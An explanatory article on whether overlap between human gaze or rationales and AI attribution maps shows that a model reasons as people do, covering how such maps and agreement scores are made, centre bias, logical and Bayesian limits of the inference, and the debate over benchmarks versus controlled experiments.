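# Does matching human attention show that an AI model reasons as people do?

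## What is compared and how agreement is scored

Researchers compare human and machine attention to find out whether an AI model relies on the same parts of an input as a person does. They record which parts of an image someone looks at, or which words of a text someone marks as the reason for a judgement. Then they compute which parts of the same input drove a model's output, and measure how well the two match. People often take a good match as a sign that the model decides the way a person does.

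*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) shows a chest X-ray overlaid with different heat maps. One shows where one radiologist looked while dictating a report, and another averages the gaze of four more radiologists. Others mark the regions that contributed most to the output of neural networks trained to label abnormalities. Another shows where radiologists look on average across all the X-rays, and contains no information about this particular patient.

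Suppose the radiologist's map and a network's map are both brightest over the same patch of lung. The match alone doesn't show that the network detected what the radiologist saw there, or that it reached its label in the same way. Radiologists may look at that patch on every X-ray, whether or not the patient is sick. The network may respond to something in the patch that no radiologist would care about. Or the network's map may be a poor record of what the network used.

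Agreement is the measured similarity between the two maps. A decision process is the set of features that a person or model extracts from the input, together with the rule that turns those features into an answer. Agreement scores compare locations in the input without measuring how the person or model uses the information there. Knowing how researchers make each map and what the scores count helps in judging how far agreement can stand in for a decision process.

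### How researchers make human maps

Human eyes move in jumps and pause briefly between them. People take in most visual detail during these pauses, called fixations. Sharp vision covers only about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, so people have to move their eyes around an image to inspect it properly.

The radiologists' gaze data come from *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which was built with five thoracic radiologists. A camera below the screen recorded each radiologist's gaze 1,000 times a second. To calibrate it, the radiologist looked at 13 targets spread over the screen; the remaining error averaged 0.44 degrees in the main phase. Software used the eye's speed and acceleration to separate fixations from jumps. To make a gaze map, the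 researchers drew a soft round blob (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree) at each fixation, made it stronger for longer fixations, and added up the blobs.

A heat map shows where people looked, but not when or in what order. It would not show, for example, that radiologists in the REFLACX recordings were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they named it aloud.

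Eye tracking needs equipment and a cooperative participant, so some researchers use a mouse instead. In one method, which Das and colleagues developed for questions about images, participants start with a blurred picture and rub the cursor over the regions they want to see sharply. The resulting attention map records what they chose to uncover. A third approach is to ask people to outline the relevant region or highlight the words that support their answer. People make these marks, called human rationales, deliberately and often after they have decided on an answer.

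These methods give different results. After each dictation, the REFLACX radiologists also drew ellipses around the abnormalities they found. The correlation between a reading's gaze map and its ellipses averaged only 0.380. The average gaze over all X-rays, shifted to fit the patient's chest, had a correlation of 0.326 with the same ellipses. Gaze maps and ellipses surely differ partly because radiologists have to search the whole chest to rule things out, then mark only what they find.

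*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of the collection method. Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories, such as lighthouse, office and desert, three times. In the first round, they pressed a key to choose a category while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the second, they also tried to look at the areas that mattered most for their choice. In the third, they drew a polygon around the relevant area after choosing. The researchers compared all three sets of human maps with the same maps from one image classifier.

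| Human task | Correlation with the classifier's map, all images | Overlap, single objects | Overlap, indoor scenes | Overlap, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze while sorting | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate looking | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

"Overlap" here is the share of area two maps have in common when each keeps only its strongest 5%. Every row uses the same network, photographs and participants, yet the correlation nearly doubles when people use a mouse. The drawn maps correlated more strongly with the classifier's maps (0.54) than with the same people's ordinary gaze (0.39), but they overlapped less with the classifier's maps (0.30) than with gaze (0.37).

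The rounds always came in the same order, so by the time people drew on the pictures, they had already seen them twice. Müller and colleagues doubt that this changed the drawings much, but their design cannot rule it out. They also warn against choosing drawing because it gives the higher score, which would be circular in a study meant to test similarity. Their participants drew very different areas for deserts and offices. In the desert pictures, some outlined all the sand and others only a small patch.

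### How researchers make model maps

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. There are several ways to compute one, and they can give different scores for the same model and image.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, attention weights are numbers that set how much one position draws on another. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) turned such weights into a picture in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. Their vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and wrote a caption word by word. For each word, the model computed 196 weights, one per patch. The researchers averaged the weights over all the words, arranged the averages in a grid and stretched it to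 the size of the image.

The transformer decoders, the parts that write the caption, had four layers with eight attention "heads" each, so every word came with 32 sets of weights. The researchers reported only the head that best matched human gaze. They chose it on four fifths of the images and scored it on the rest, to avoid inflating the result. But the score still describes only the most human-like head, and the other 31 also feed into the caption. Researchers who study language models have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain outputs at all.

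Gradient maps don't require attention weights. A classifier computes a score for each possible label, and the gradient is the rate at which that score changes when one pixel's brightness changes slightly. A map of these rates, usually without their signs, shows where the score is most sensitive. But part of an image can contribute to the score even if small changes to it have little effect. If the score for "lighthouse" is already near its maximum, small changes to the lighthouse may barely change the score, and the gradient there will be close to zero.

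Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the method that researchers have used most often to compare image classifiers with people. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image in many successive layers. The last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some learned feature. In the network that Müller and colleagues used, there were 2,048 grids of 14 × 14 cells. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

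1. Choose a label $c$ and compute how its score $y_c$ would change with each cell of each grid $A^k$.
2. Average those rates over the cells of a grid, which gives one weight per grid: $\alpha_k = \text{mean}_{ij}\,(\partial y_c / \partial A^k_{ij})$.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add up the grids and set negative values to zero: $L_c = \max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$.
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

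The last step makes Grad-CAM maps smooth, low-resolution blobs, and the Gaussian makes gaze maps smooth blobs too. Some of the resemblance between them therefore comes from how researchers draw them. Grad-CAM also produces a separate map for each label, whereas a radiologist looks for every abnormality in a single reading. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had to merge the maps for their 14 labels to get one map per X-ray. They tried three ways of weighting the maps, and the choice changed the scores.

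Occlusion is the most literal method. The researcher covers one patch of the image, for example with a grey square, runs the model again and records how far the score for the label falls. Repeating this for every patch gives a map of $f(x) - f(x_{\text{patch } i \text{ covered}})$, where $f$ is the model's score and $x$ is the image. A major strength of occlusion is that it actually changes the input, but it can still mislead. A photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the square rather than because of what it hides. And if an X-ray shows two lesions and either is enough for the label, covering them one at a time may change nothing, so both will appear irrelevant.

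Such maps can be judged on plausibility or faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing or human-like an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Agreement with a gaze map or a rationale measures plausibility. A map can be plausible but unfaithful if the method of drawing it favours sharp, object-shaped regions regardless of what the network did. A faithful map can also look implausible. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, an accurate map will mark the water, which people will find odd.

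### The word "attention"

Both fields use the term "attention map", but for different things. Human attention is selective. Someone who looks at the left lung sees the right lung poorly, and can decide to look there next. Müller and colleagues point out that a standard convolutional network processes the whole image, so a dark region on its map received as much processing as a bright one but contributed little to the label.

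Transformers seem closer to the human case, since they contain a component called self-attention. Its formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more: a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The product $QK^{T}$ compares every query with every key, and its entries are large where the two point in similar directions. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of a key, keeps the numbers in a workable range. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. The output for each patch is then an average of all the values, weighted toward the patches whose keys best match its query.

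Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention groups similar image patches together. Psychologists would call this grouping by similarity, as when people see a row of red dots among blue ones as a unit. They add that information in these models flows only forwards, from the image to the output, whereas human attention also depends on feedback from goals and expectations.

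Two experiments tested five families of vision transformer. The first used rows of shapes that alternated in one property, such as hue, size or orientation. The output of the attention modules separated the two groups of shapes in nearly every layer. The second used displays with an odd one out, which people spot almost at once. On synthetic displays, most of the models' attention maps did no better than chance at finding the odd item. On natural photographs, the odd item got a lower peak value than the objects around it in every layer of every model, except for some later layers of two models.

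Mehrani and Tsotsos measured the output of the attention module, averaged over its channels. They note that this differs from the attention maps that other researchers usually display. Their result has limited implications for gaze studies because it is more about what the mechanism does than about whether a particular map resembles gaze.

Later work has complicated the grouping account without restoring the old analogy. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found that the early layers of many of these models attend more to similar patches, but they point out that attending to dissimilar patches can also be useful because it supplies context. People group things too, and *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) models how they group the parts of objects by simulating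 attention that spreads within an object according to the similarity between a transformer's patches. Self-attention may well resemble some human processes, but identifying them requires experiments, because the name "attention" is not evidence of which ones it resembles.

### The scores

Most of the common metrics for scoring how well two maps agree come from research on saliency models, which predict where people will look in a picture. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compares eight of them. Here $P_i$ is the model map's value at location $i$, and $Q_i$ is the gaze map's value there.

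Pearson correlation asks whether the two maps rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Q_i-\bar Q)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between two attention maps is 1 if they differ only in brightness and contrast, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Marking a place where nobody looked lowers the score as much as missing a place where people looked.

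Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) works from the fixations themselves, without the blur. It rescales the model map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the $N$ fixated locations:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{fixations } f} \frac{P_f-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

A score of 0 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that the model map averaged one standard deviation above its own mean at the places where people looked.

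AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sounds forbidding and has a simple reading. Pick one location where someone looked and another at random from the same image. AUC is the probability that the model map has the higher value at the fixated one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(P_{\text{fixated}} > P_{\text{random}}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(P_{\text{fixated}} = P_{\text{random}})$$

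Chance is 0.5. Only the order of the values matters, so a map with a faint haze over the whole image loses little.

Shuffled AUC uses the same formula but takes the comparison location from places where people fixated on other images. This test is harder because the map has to distinguish where people looked on this image from where they tend to look on any image.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probabilities that add up to one, and measures how badly the model map would serve as a forecast of the gaze map:

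$$\text{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

A score of zero means perfect agreement, and larger scores mean worse agreement. If the model map is zero anywhere that people looked, the score is infinite. In practice, researchers add a tiny constant, which makes the score very large but finite.

Intersection over union (IoU) is for regions with hard edges, such as outlines drawn by hand:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

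Here $A$ and $B$ are the two marked areas. The score is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Using it on heat maps requires choosing a cut-off, which affects the result. The overlap in the table above is the Dice score, a similar measure that divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas.

The choice between these scores can change a conclusion. Müller and colleagues found that agreement depended heavily on the type of image when measured by Dice score, but not at all when measured by correlation. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) helps explain why. When saliency models produce the best map they can for each metric, different models' maps for the same metric look more alike than one model's maps for different metrics.

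### A small example, and the pull of the centre

People tend to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows, a tendency called centre bias. Photographers put their subjects there, and viewers also look there out of habit. A model that highlights the middle of every picture can therefore agree closely with human attention without understanding the images.

Suppose a photograph is divided into a 3 × 3 grid, with an object covering the middle-right and top-right cells. Viewers make ten fixations on it: four on the centre cell, four on the middle-right and two on the top-right. Another 20 fixations, pooled from other photographs, cluster in the middle, as fixations usually do. Two maps are scored for this photograph. One is a central blob that would be identical for any picture, and the other marks only the object.

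| Cell | Fixations on this image | Fixations on other images | Central blob | Object map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle right | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top-right corner | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other three edge cells | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of the other three corners | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary AUC compares the blob's value at each fixation with its value at a cell drawn at random from the nine, counting a tie as half a win. The value at the centre is 3, which beats eight cells and ties with one (itself), for a score of 8.5 out of 9. The value at the middle-right cell is 2, which beats the four corners and ties with the four edge cells, for a score of 6 out of 9. The value at the top-right corner beats no cells and ties with the four corners, for a score of 2 out of 9. Averaging over the ten fixations gives (4 × 8.5 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 2) / 90, or 0.69.

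At six of the fixations, the object map's value is 1, which beats seven cells and ties with two, for 8 out of 9. At the four central fixations its value is 0, which ties with seven cells, for 3½ out of 9. Its score is therefore (6 × 8 + 4 × 3.5) / 90, or 0.69. This is exactly the score of the map that contains no information about the picture, even though the object map locates the object.

For shuffled AUC, the comparisons come from the pool of 20. The blob now beats 12 and ties with 8 at the centre (16 out of 20), beats 4 and ties with 8 at the middle-right cell (8 out of 20), and ties with 4 at the corner (2 out of 20). Its average is (4 × 16 + 4 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 200 = 0.50, which is chance level. The object map scores (6 × 18.5 + 4 × 8.5) / 200 = 0.725.

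| Score | Central blob | Object map |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| NSS | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.94 | infinite |
| IoU with the fixated cells | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For IoU, the blob's marked area is every cell with a value of at least 2. The blob scores far better than the object map on KL divergence, because the object map is zero at the centre, where four fixations fell.

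For 300 photographs that 39 people viewed for two seconds each, Bylinskii and colleagues report an AUC of 0.78 for a plain central blob and 0.80 for one person's gaze map, used to predict everyone else's fixations. Under shuffled AUC, the blob's score fell to 0.51 and the gaze map's to 0.64.

Newer models still have this problem. Christian and colleagues asked people to describe photographs, and found that the average gaze on the other photographs correlated with a person's gaze on a given photograph at 94% of the level two people reach with each other. The best of the four models they had trained reached only 89%. They then removed centre bias statistically by measuring how well each map predicted gaze after accounting for the average map. The average map's own score fell to about zero by construction. The best model's score fell to 54%, so it did carry information about individual images,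 though much less than its first score suggested.

X-rays are an extreme case because lungs sit in nearly the same place on every film, so even a bare outline of them is a strong baseline. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used shuffled AUC and also subtracted each map's correlation with average gaze from its correlation with the radiologists' gaze on the given X-ray. On the grid above, that subtraction gives −0.31 for the blob and 0.79 for the object map.

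Shuffled AUC can give a map a lower score for correctly predicting fixations at the centre. Suppose all ten fixations fall on the centre cell because the object is there, and a map marks only that cell. The map is perfect, but its shuffled AUC against the same pool is 0.80. An equally perfect map of an object in one corner scores 0.975. Some researchers avoid shuffled AUC for this reason, and it makes sense to report corrected and uncorrected scores together.

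### Other people as the ceiling

People differ in where they look, so no model can be expected to match one person's gaze perfectly. Researchers therefore measure how well one person's gaze map matches other people's, called inter-observer agreement, and use it as a ceiling. They then express the model's score as a percentage of the human score.

The ceiling depends on whether individuals or groups are used to predict other people's gaze. One person's map of a photograph may rest on only four to six fixations, so two people's maps will differ a good deal by chance. Christian and colleagues compared people in pairs and found an average rank correlation of 0.248 when the viewers described the scene and 0.272 when they said what someone in the picture was paying attention to. A model that reaches 89% of the 0.248 ceiling has a correlation of about 0.22 with a person's gaze. Bylinskii and colleagues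 measured how well groups of increasing size predict other groups, then extrapolated to infinitely many viewers. This raised the AUC from 0.80 for a single person to 0.92. The same model would look considerably less human against a ceiling of 0.92 than against one of 0.80.

A single person's score is not a true upper limit either. One viewer's map is a few isolated spots, so a broad, smooth map can score better by partly covering the places where different people looked. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, the central blob had a KL divergence of 1.24 from the group's gaze, while a single viewer had 6.19 (lower is better). Blurring the maps of the four models Christian and colleagues used also raised every model's score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling, without changing anything the models had computed.

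Correcting for centre bias also lowers the ceiling set by agreement between people. The radiologists' inter-observer AUC fell from 0.790 to 0.558 after shuffling, where chance is 0.5. Most of what one radiologist's gaze reveals about another's is where radiologists look on any chest X-ray. A network that matches a fellow radiologist on shuffled AUC therefore scores only slightly above chance.

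## What agreement could prove in principle

Inferring a shared way of deciding from two similar maps takes three steps:

1. The gaze map or human rationale reflects how the person reached the decision.
2. The attribution map reflects how the model reached its output.
3. Because the two maps overlap, the person and the model share a decision process.

Experiments on people can show how much gaze reveals about their decisions, and experiments that alter models can show how well attribution maps reveal what the models depend on. But inferring a shared process from overlap between gaze maps and attribution maps is partly a matter of logic, and the inference could fail even if both maps were perfectly accurate.

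### The case for trusting overlap

Model developers have a practical reason to infer from matching attention that a model reasons as people do. A classifier can reach the right answer through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. If the test images contain the same cue, developers cannot detect the shortcut from accuracy alone. But people usually know which part of an image matters for a task, so a model that consistently relies on that part seems less likely to be using a shortcut.

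In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) turned this reasoning into measurements. They write $G$ for the pixels that matter to a person and $S$ for the pixels that an attribution method marks as important to the model. Besides intersection over union, they compute the share of $G$ that falls in $S$ and the share of $S$ that falls in $G$. If nearly all of $S$ lies in $G$ but covers little of it, the model relied on part of the object, such as a dog's face. If $S$ covers $G$ and much else, the model also used the surroundings, such as the street around a cab. They call a correct answer with a high intersection over union "human aligned" and take this to mean that the model's rationale matches a person's.

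In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average such scores over a whole dataset to measure how often a model decides "for the right reasons". They also record how often the model's most important pixel lies in the human region. In one test, they trained two networks to read handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner of each image. The colours were random in the first network's training images but indicated the digit in the second's. On test images where the colour indicated the digit, the networks were 98.1% and 99.6% accurate, but the most important pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of images for the first and only 4.8% for the second. When the colours were random, the second network's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

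A similar test used photographs of faces in which hair colour predicted smiling. A network trained on them was 93.6% accurate on similarly skewed photographs, yet its most important pixel was never in the mouth region. A network trained on balanced photographs had its most important pixel there 26.3% of the time.

These results are good evidence that agreement scores can expose shortcuts nobody thought to look for, but in both tests the informative scores were the low ones. Bang and colleagues scored 195 classifiers of everyday photographs and found that some had high agreement but low accuracy. They suggest that a shortcut can lie inside the object. For example, a network might recognise apples only by their redness, and its map would still cover the apple. Agreement also did not correlate with how well the networks learned new categories from one example each, although Bang and colleagues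 note that the test's small, simple images may not have required human-like reasoning.

Neither project recorded how people judged the images. For everyday photographs, the human region was a box that annotators had drawn around the object, and for smiles it was an area around the corners of the mouth. Other regions would have been just as reasonable. People can also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes, and networks can succeed using different regions. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile network, all 92–93% accurate. The most important pixel fell on the mouth in 84% of images for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose. Boggust and colleagues treat the faithfulness of the attribution maps as a separate issue. Both projects therefore assume the first two steps of the inference.

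### Two clocks with the same face

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine a similar argument in neuroscience, where researchers compare networks with brain activity and behaviour. Applied to attention, it goes like this:

- If a model decides as people do, its map will match theirs.
- The model's map matches theirs.
- Therefore, the model decides as people do.

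Logicians call this affirming the consequent. It is invalid because the maps could match for some other reason. The argument would be valid if the first premise were reversed to "if the maps match, the model decides as people do." But Guest and Martin doubt that anyone explicitly believes such a premise about a system as complex as the brain. A model that works like the brain should fit the data, but a good fit is not enough to show that it works like the brain.

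Their illustration is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other is digital, so studying the inside of one teaches you nothing about the inside of the other. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

Comparing a model's attention with people's can reveal more than comparing their outputs alone, because an attribution map describes which parts of the input affected the model's output. However, the map does not show how the model combined those parts.

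### Same inputs, opposite answers

Suppose a diagnosis depends on two signs in an X-ray, one in each lung. A radiologist calls the patient sick only if both signs are present (the AND rule). A model calls the patient sick if either is present (the OR rule). In the notation used here, 1 means a sign is present and 0 means it is absent. For a patient with both signs, written (1,1), the radiologist and the model both answer "sick".

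Shapley values are a standard way to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The inputs are switched on one at a time from a baseline, here (0,0), and each input's Shapley value is how much it changes the output, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of switching on | AND: credit to left, right | OR: credit to left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Right, then left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
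| Average | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The two maps are identical, and neither contains an error. But the radiologist diagnoses a patient with only the left sign, (1,0), as healthy, while the model classifies that patient as sick. So the maps can match perfectly for one patient even when the radiologist and the model reach opposite diagnoses for the next.

Occlusion can tell these two rules apart, since covering one sign changes only the AND rule's answer. But it cannot distinguish some other pairs. For example, another rule might answer "sick" whenever the two lungs look alike, whether both signs are present or both are absent. At (1,1), its occlusion scores are the same as the AND rule's, but the two rules give different answers for a patient with neither sign.

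Comparing Shapley maps for the patient with one sign would also separate AND from OR. But so would simply comparing the two diagnoses.

### Same place, same features, same computation

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. The two clocks are alike at the computational level, since both tell the time, but differ at the other two. Brains and computer chips differ in their physical parts, so the claim that a model reasons as people do has to be about the computational and algorithmic levels.

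People can read at least three claims of this sort into a pair of matching maps:

| Claim | Meaning | How it can hold while the next claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same input used | Both depend on the same part of the image | One responds to an animal's outline, the other to its fur |
| Same features | Both extract the same information from that part | One needs both signs of a disease, the other needs either |
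| Same computation | Both combine the same features by the same rule | – |

Matching attention maps directly support only the claim that the person and the model used the same parts of the input, which is weaker than a match at any of Marr's levels. Features belong to the algorithmic level because they are how the input is represented. Someone who knew both the features and the rule that turns them into answers could predict how the person and the model would answer on new images.

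People and models can use different information from the same region of an image. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by the shape and answered "cat", while the image classifiers of the time often went by the texture. Both cues occupy the same pixels, so a heat map that covers the animal cannot show which one the network used.

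Overlap does not even guarantee the same answer. One photograph in *Shared Interest* shows a truck clearing snow. The network's map closely overlapped the human region, but the network answered "pickup" instead of the correct label, "snowplow".

### What attribution scores leave open

The AND and OR rules might look like a contrived coincidence. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such coincidences are always available for an important class of attribution methods. The class includes SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Methods in this class have two properties. They are complete, meaning that the scores $\phi_j$ of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

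$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_{\text{baseline}})]$$

They are also linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

With a single input, completeness alone determines the score. For example, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, the models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so the input gets a score of 1 in each. But at $x = 1$, $f$ is rising and $g$ is falling. Someone who concludes from the positive score that a slightly larger input would raise the output will be right about $f$ but wrong about $g$.

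The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the input in question and any score, a flexible enough family of models, such as neural networks, contains a model with exactly that behaviour and score. This is because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline, and one can adjust that behaviour freely.

Suppose a user wants to know from the score which of two behaviours a model has. Let specificity be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any test based on the score alone,

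$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem is about the worst case, which models trained on real data might avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five datasets of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether changing a feature would affect the output, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method they tried did about as well as guessing. The image tests scored individual pixels, so they may be harder than comparing whole regions with gaze.

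The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or attention weights, because their values do not add up to a difference in output. Their reliability still has to be tested in other ways.

If two models behave differently but produce the same attribution map for an image, they will also get the same score for agreement with human gaze, so the score cannot reveal the difference between them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question about the model and answering it by changing the input and running the model many times. For example, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, whether it responds to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark.

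*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions in which one group of inputs is correlated. It also gives a positive result for methods that instead score groups of inputs together.

### How much a match should change one's mind

Science rarely offers deductive proof, so a deductively invalid argument may still be a reasonable inference. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* makes this point about affirming the consequent, arguing that most situations in life call for learning from experience rather than deduction. Guest and Martin accept that wording such as "may" can make the argument probabilistic. If a hypothesis predicts a match, finding one should make the hypothesis more probable. The size of the increase depends on how often a match would occur if the hypothesis were false.

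Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that, before seeing any maps, a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 that a model shares people's decision process. If it does, the maps will match 90% of the time. If it does not, they will match with some probability $b$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{shared} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times b}$$

| Chance of a match without a shared process ($b$) | Probability of a shared process after a match | After a mismatch |
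|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Suppose a researcher starts with a 0.2 probability that a model and people share a reasoning process. If 70% of unshared processes would also match human attention, finding a match barely raises that probability. If only 10% would, a match makes a shared process more likely than not.

$b$ is probably high for many photographs. When a picture has one large object in the middle, almost any competent classifier will depend on that object, and even a blob at the centre of the image will match people's gaze fairly well. Correcting for centre bias lowers $b$ because it removes some of the matches that any model could get.

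Adding more images of the same kind helps less than it seems, because the matches may not be independent. With $b$ at 70%, ten independent matches would raise the probability to about 0.76. But if the model recognises objects by texture, and this produces a match on every picture with a single object, the ten matches would have a common cause and the last nine would add almost nothing to the first.

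### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

A better way to lower $b$ is to choose images on which different processes would produce different results. Bowers and colleagues make this case about comparisons in general between human vision and deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind modern image classifiers. Benchmarks typically give a network one score for how well it predicts people's answers or brain activity, averaged over many varied pictures. A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as an object's texture, and checks whether people and the network react alike. Bowers and colleagues argue that high benchmark scores do not show why the predictions succeed, and that models should have to pass "severe" tests, which they would probably fail if they were wrong in some relevant way.

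They support this with experiments on planted shortcuts. Malhotra and colleagues added single pixels or clouds of pixels to photographs so that the pixels revealed the category. Networks learned to use the pixels instead of the objects, even when a person could hardly see the pixels. Dujmović and colleagues then compared networks that relied on such patches with recordings from an object-sensitive area of the macaque brain. They measured which pictures each system treated as similar. For some placements of the patches, these networks matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

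An attribution map might well have exposed this shortcut by marking the patch. In that respect, attention comparisons are more informative than benchmarks that measure only answers or brain activity, but they would help much less with a shortcut in the texture of the object itself.

The article drew many replies. In a commentary published with it, Golan and colleagues argued that controlled experiments depend on the experimenter's theoretical assumptions and can miss what makes natural scenes difficult. They want models tested on both controlled experiments and large sets of natural images. They also defended neural networks as the best current models of vision, partly because a network that takes images as input makes falsifiable predictions about any picture. Love and Mok saw little point in refuting models everyone knows are incomplete, and preferred to ask which available model is most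 probable given the data. Spratling doubted that controlled experiments would change much in practice, since engineers would reduce the results to a single number for ranking networks.

Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value deep networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often reach human accuracy by strategies unlike people's. They found that this problem worsened as networks grew larger and more accurate, and propose fixing it with better training data and learning algorithms.

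Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan agreed with Bowers and colleagues and added a problem with the human data. If people respond differently when they repeat a task, several models can fit the data about as well as any model could, and a better fit to one session may just reflect chance variation in that session. Gaze is also noisy in this way, so small differences in how closely models match it are a poor guide to which model is more human.

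Bowers and colleagues answered that they had never proposed abandoning neural networks, and that few commentators had addressed the problem of confounds. This seems fair, because most of the commentaries defend networks as models worth developing, which is compatible with thinking that a high score is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Whether a mismatch is stronger evidence

If a shared process guarantees a match, then a mismatch disproves a shared process. This argument is valid, unlike the argument that a match proves a shared process. Two systems that use the same features and combine them by the same rule must depend on the same parts of the input. Showing that a model depends on different parts than people do therefore refutes all three claims in the table above. If it depends on the same parts, it may still use different features or a different rule.

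Guest and Martin observe that researchers who take a good fit as a sign that a network works like a brain rarely take its failures as proof that it doesn't. For example, tiny changes to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, although people notice no difference. Researchers tend to conclude from such errors that the network's training or design needs adjusting.

Some caution in interpreting attention maps is justified, because a person and a model could share a process and still produce maps that don't match. A radiologist may look at healthy tissue to rule out disease, and a viewer may notice an animal from the corner of an eye without looking directly at it. The attribution method may also misidentify the region the model used. Even two people's gaze maps often match poorly.

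In the Bayesian example, let $a$ be the chance of a match if the process is shared and $b$ the chance if it is not, with $a$ larger than $b$. A match multiplies the odds of a shared process by $a/b$, and a mismatch divides them by $(1-b)/(1-a)$. The mismatch is therefore stronger evidence than the match exactly when $a + b$ is greater than 1.

With the earlier figures of 0.9 and 0.7, a match multiplies the odds of a shared process by about 1.3, while a mismatch divides them by 3. These figures would be typical of pictures with one obvious object, where matches are easy to get. If the maps are so noisy that a shared process produces a match only half the time, and an unshared one 10% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by 5 and a mismatch divides them by only 1.8.

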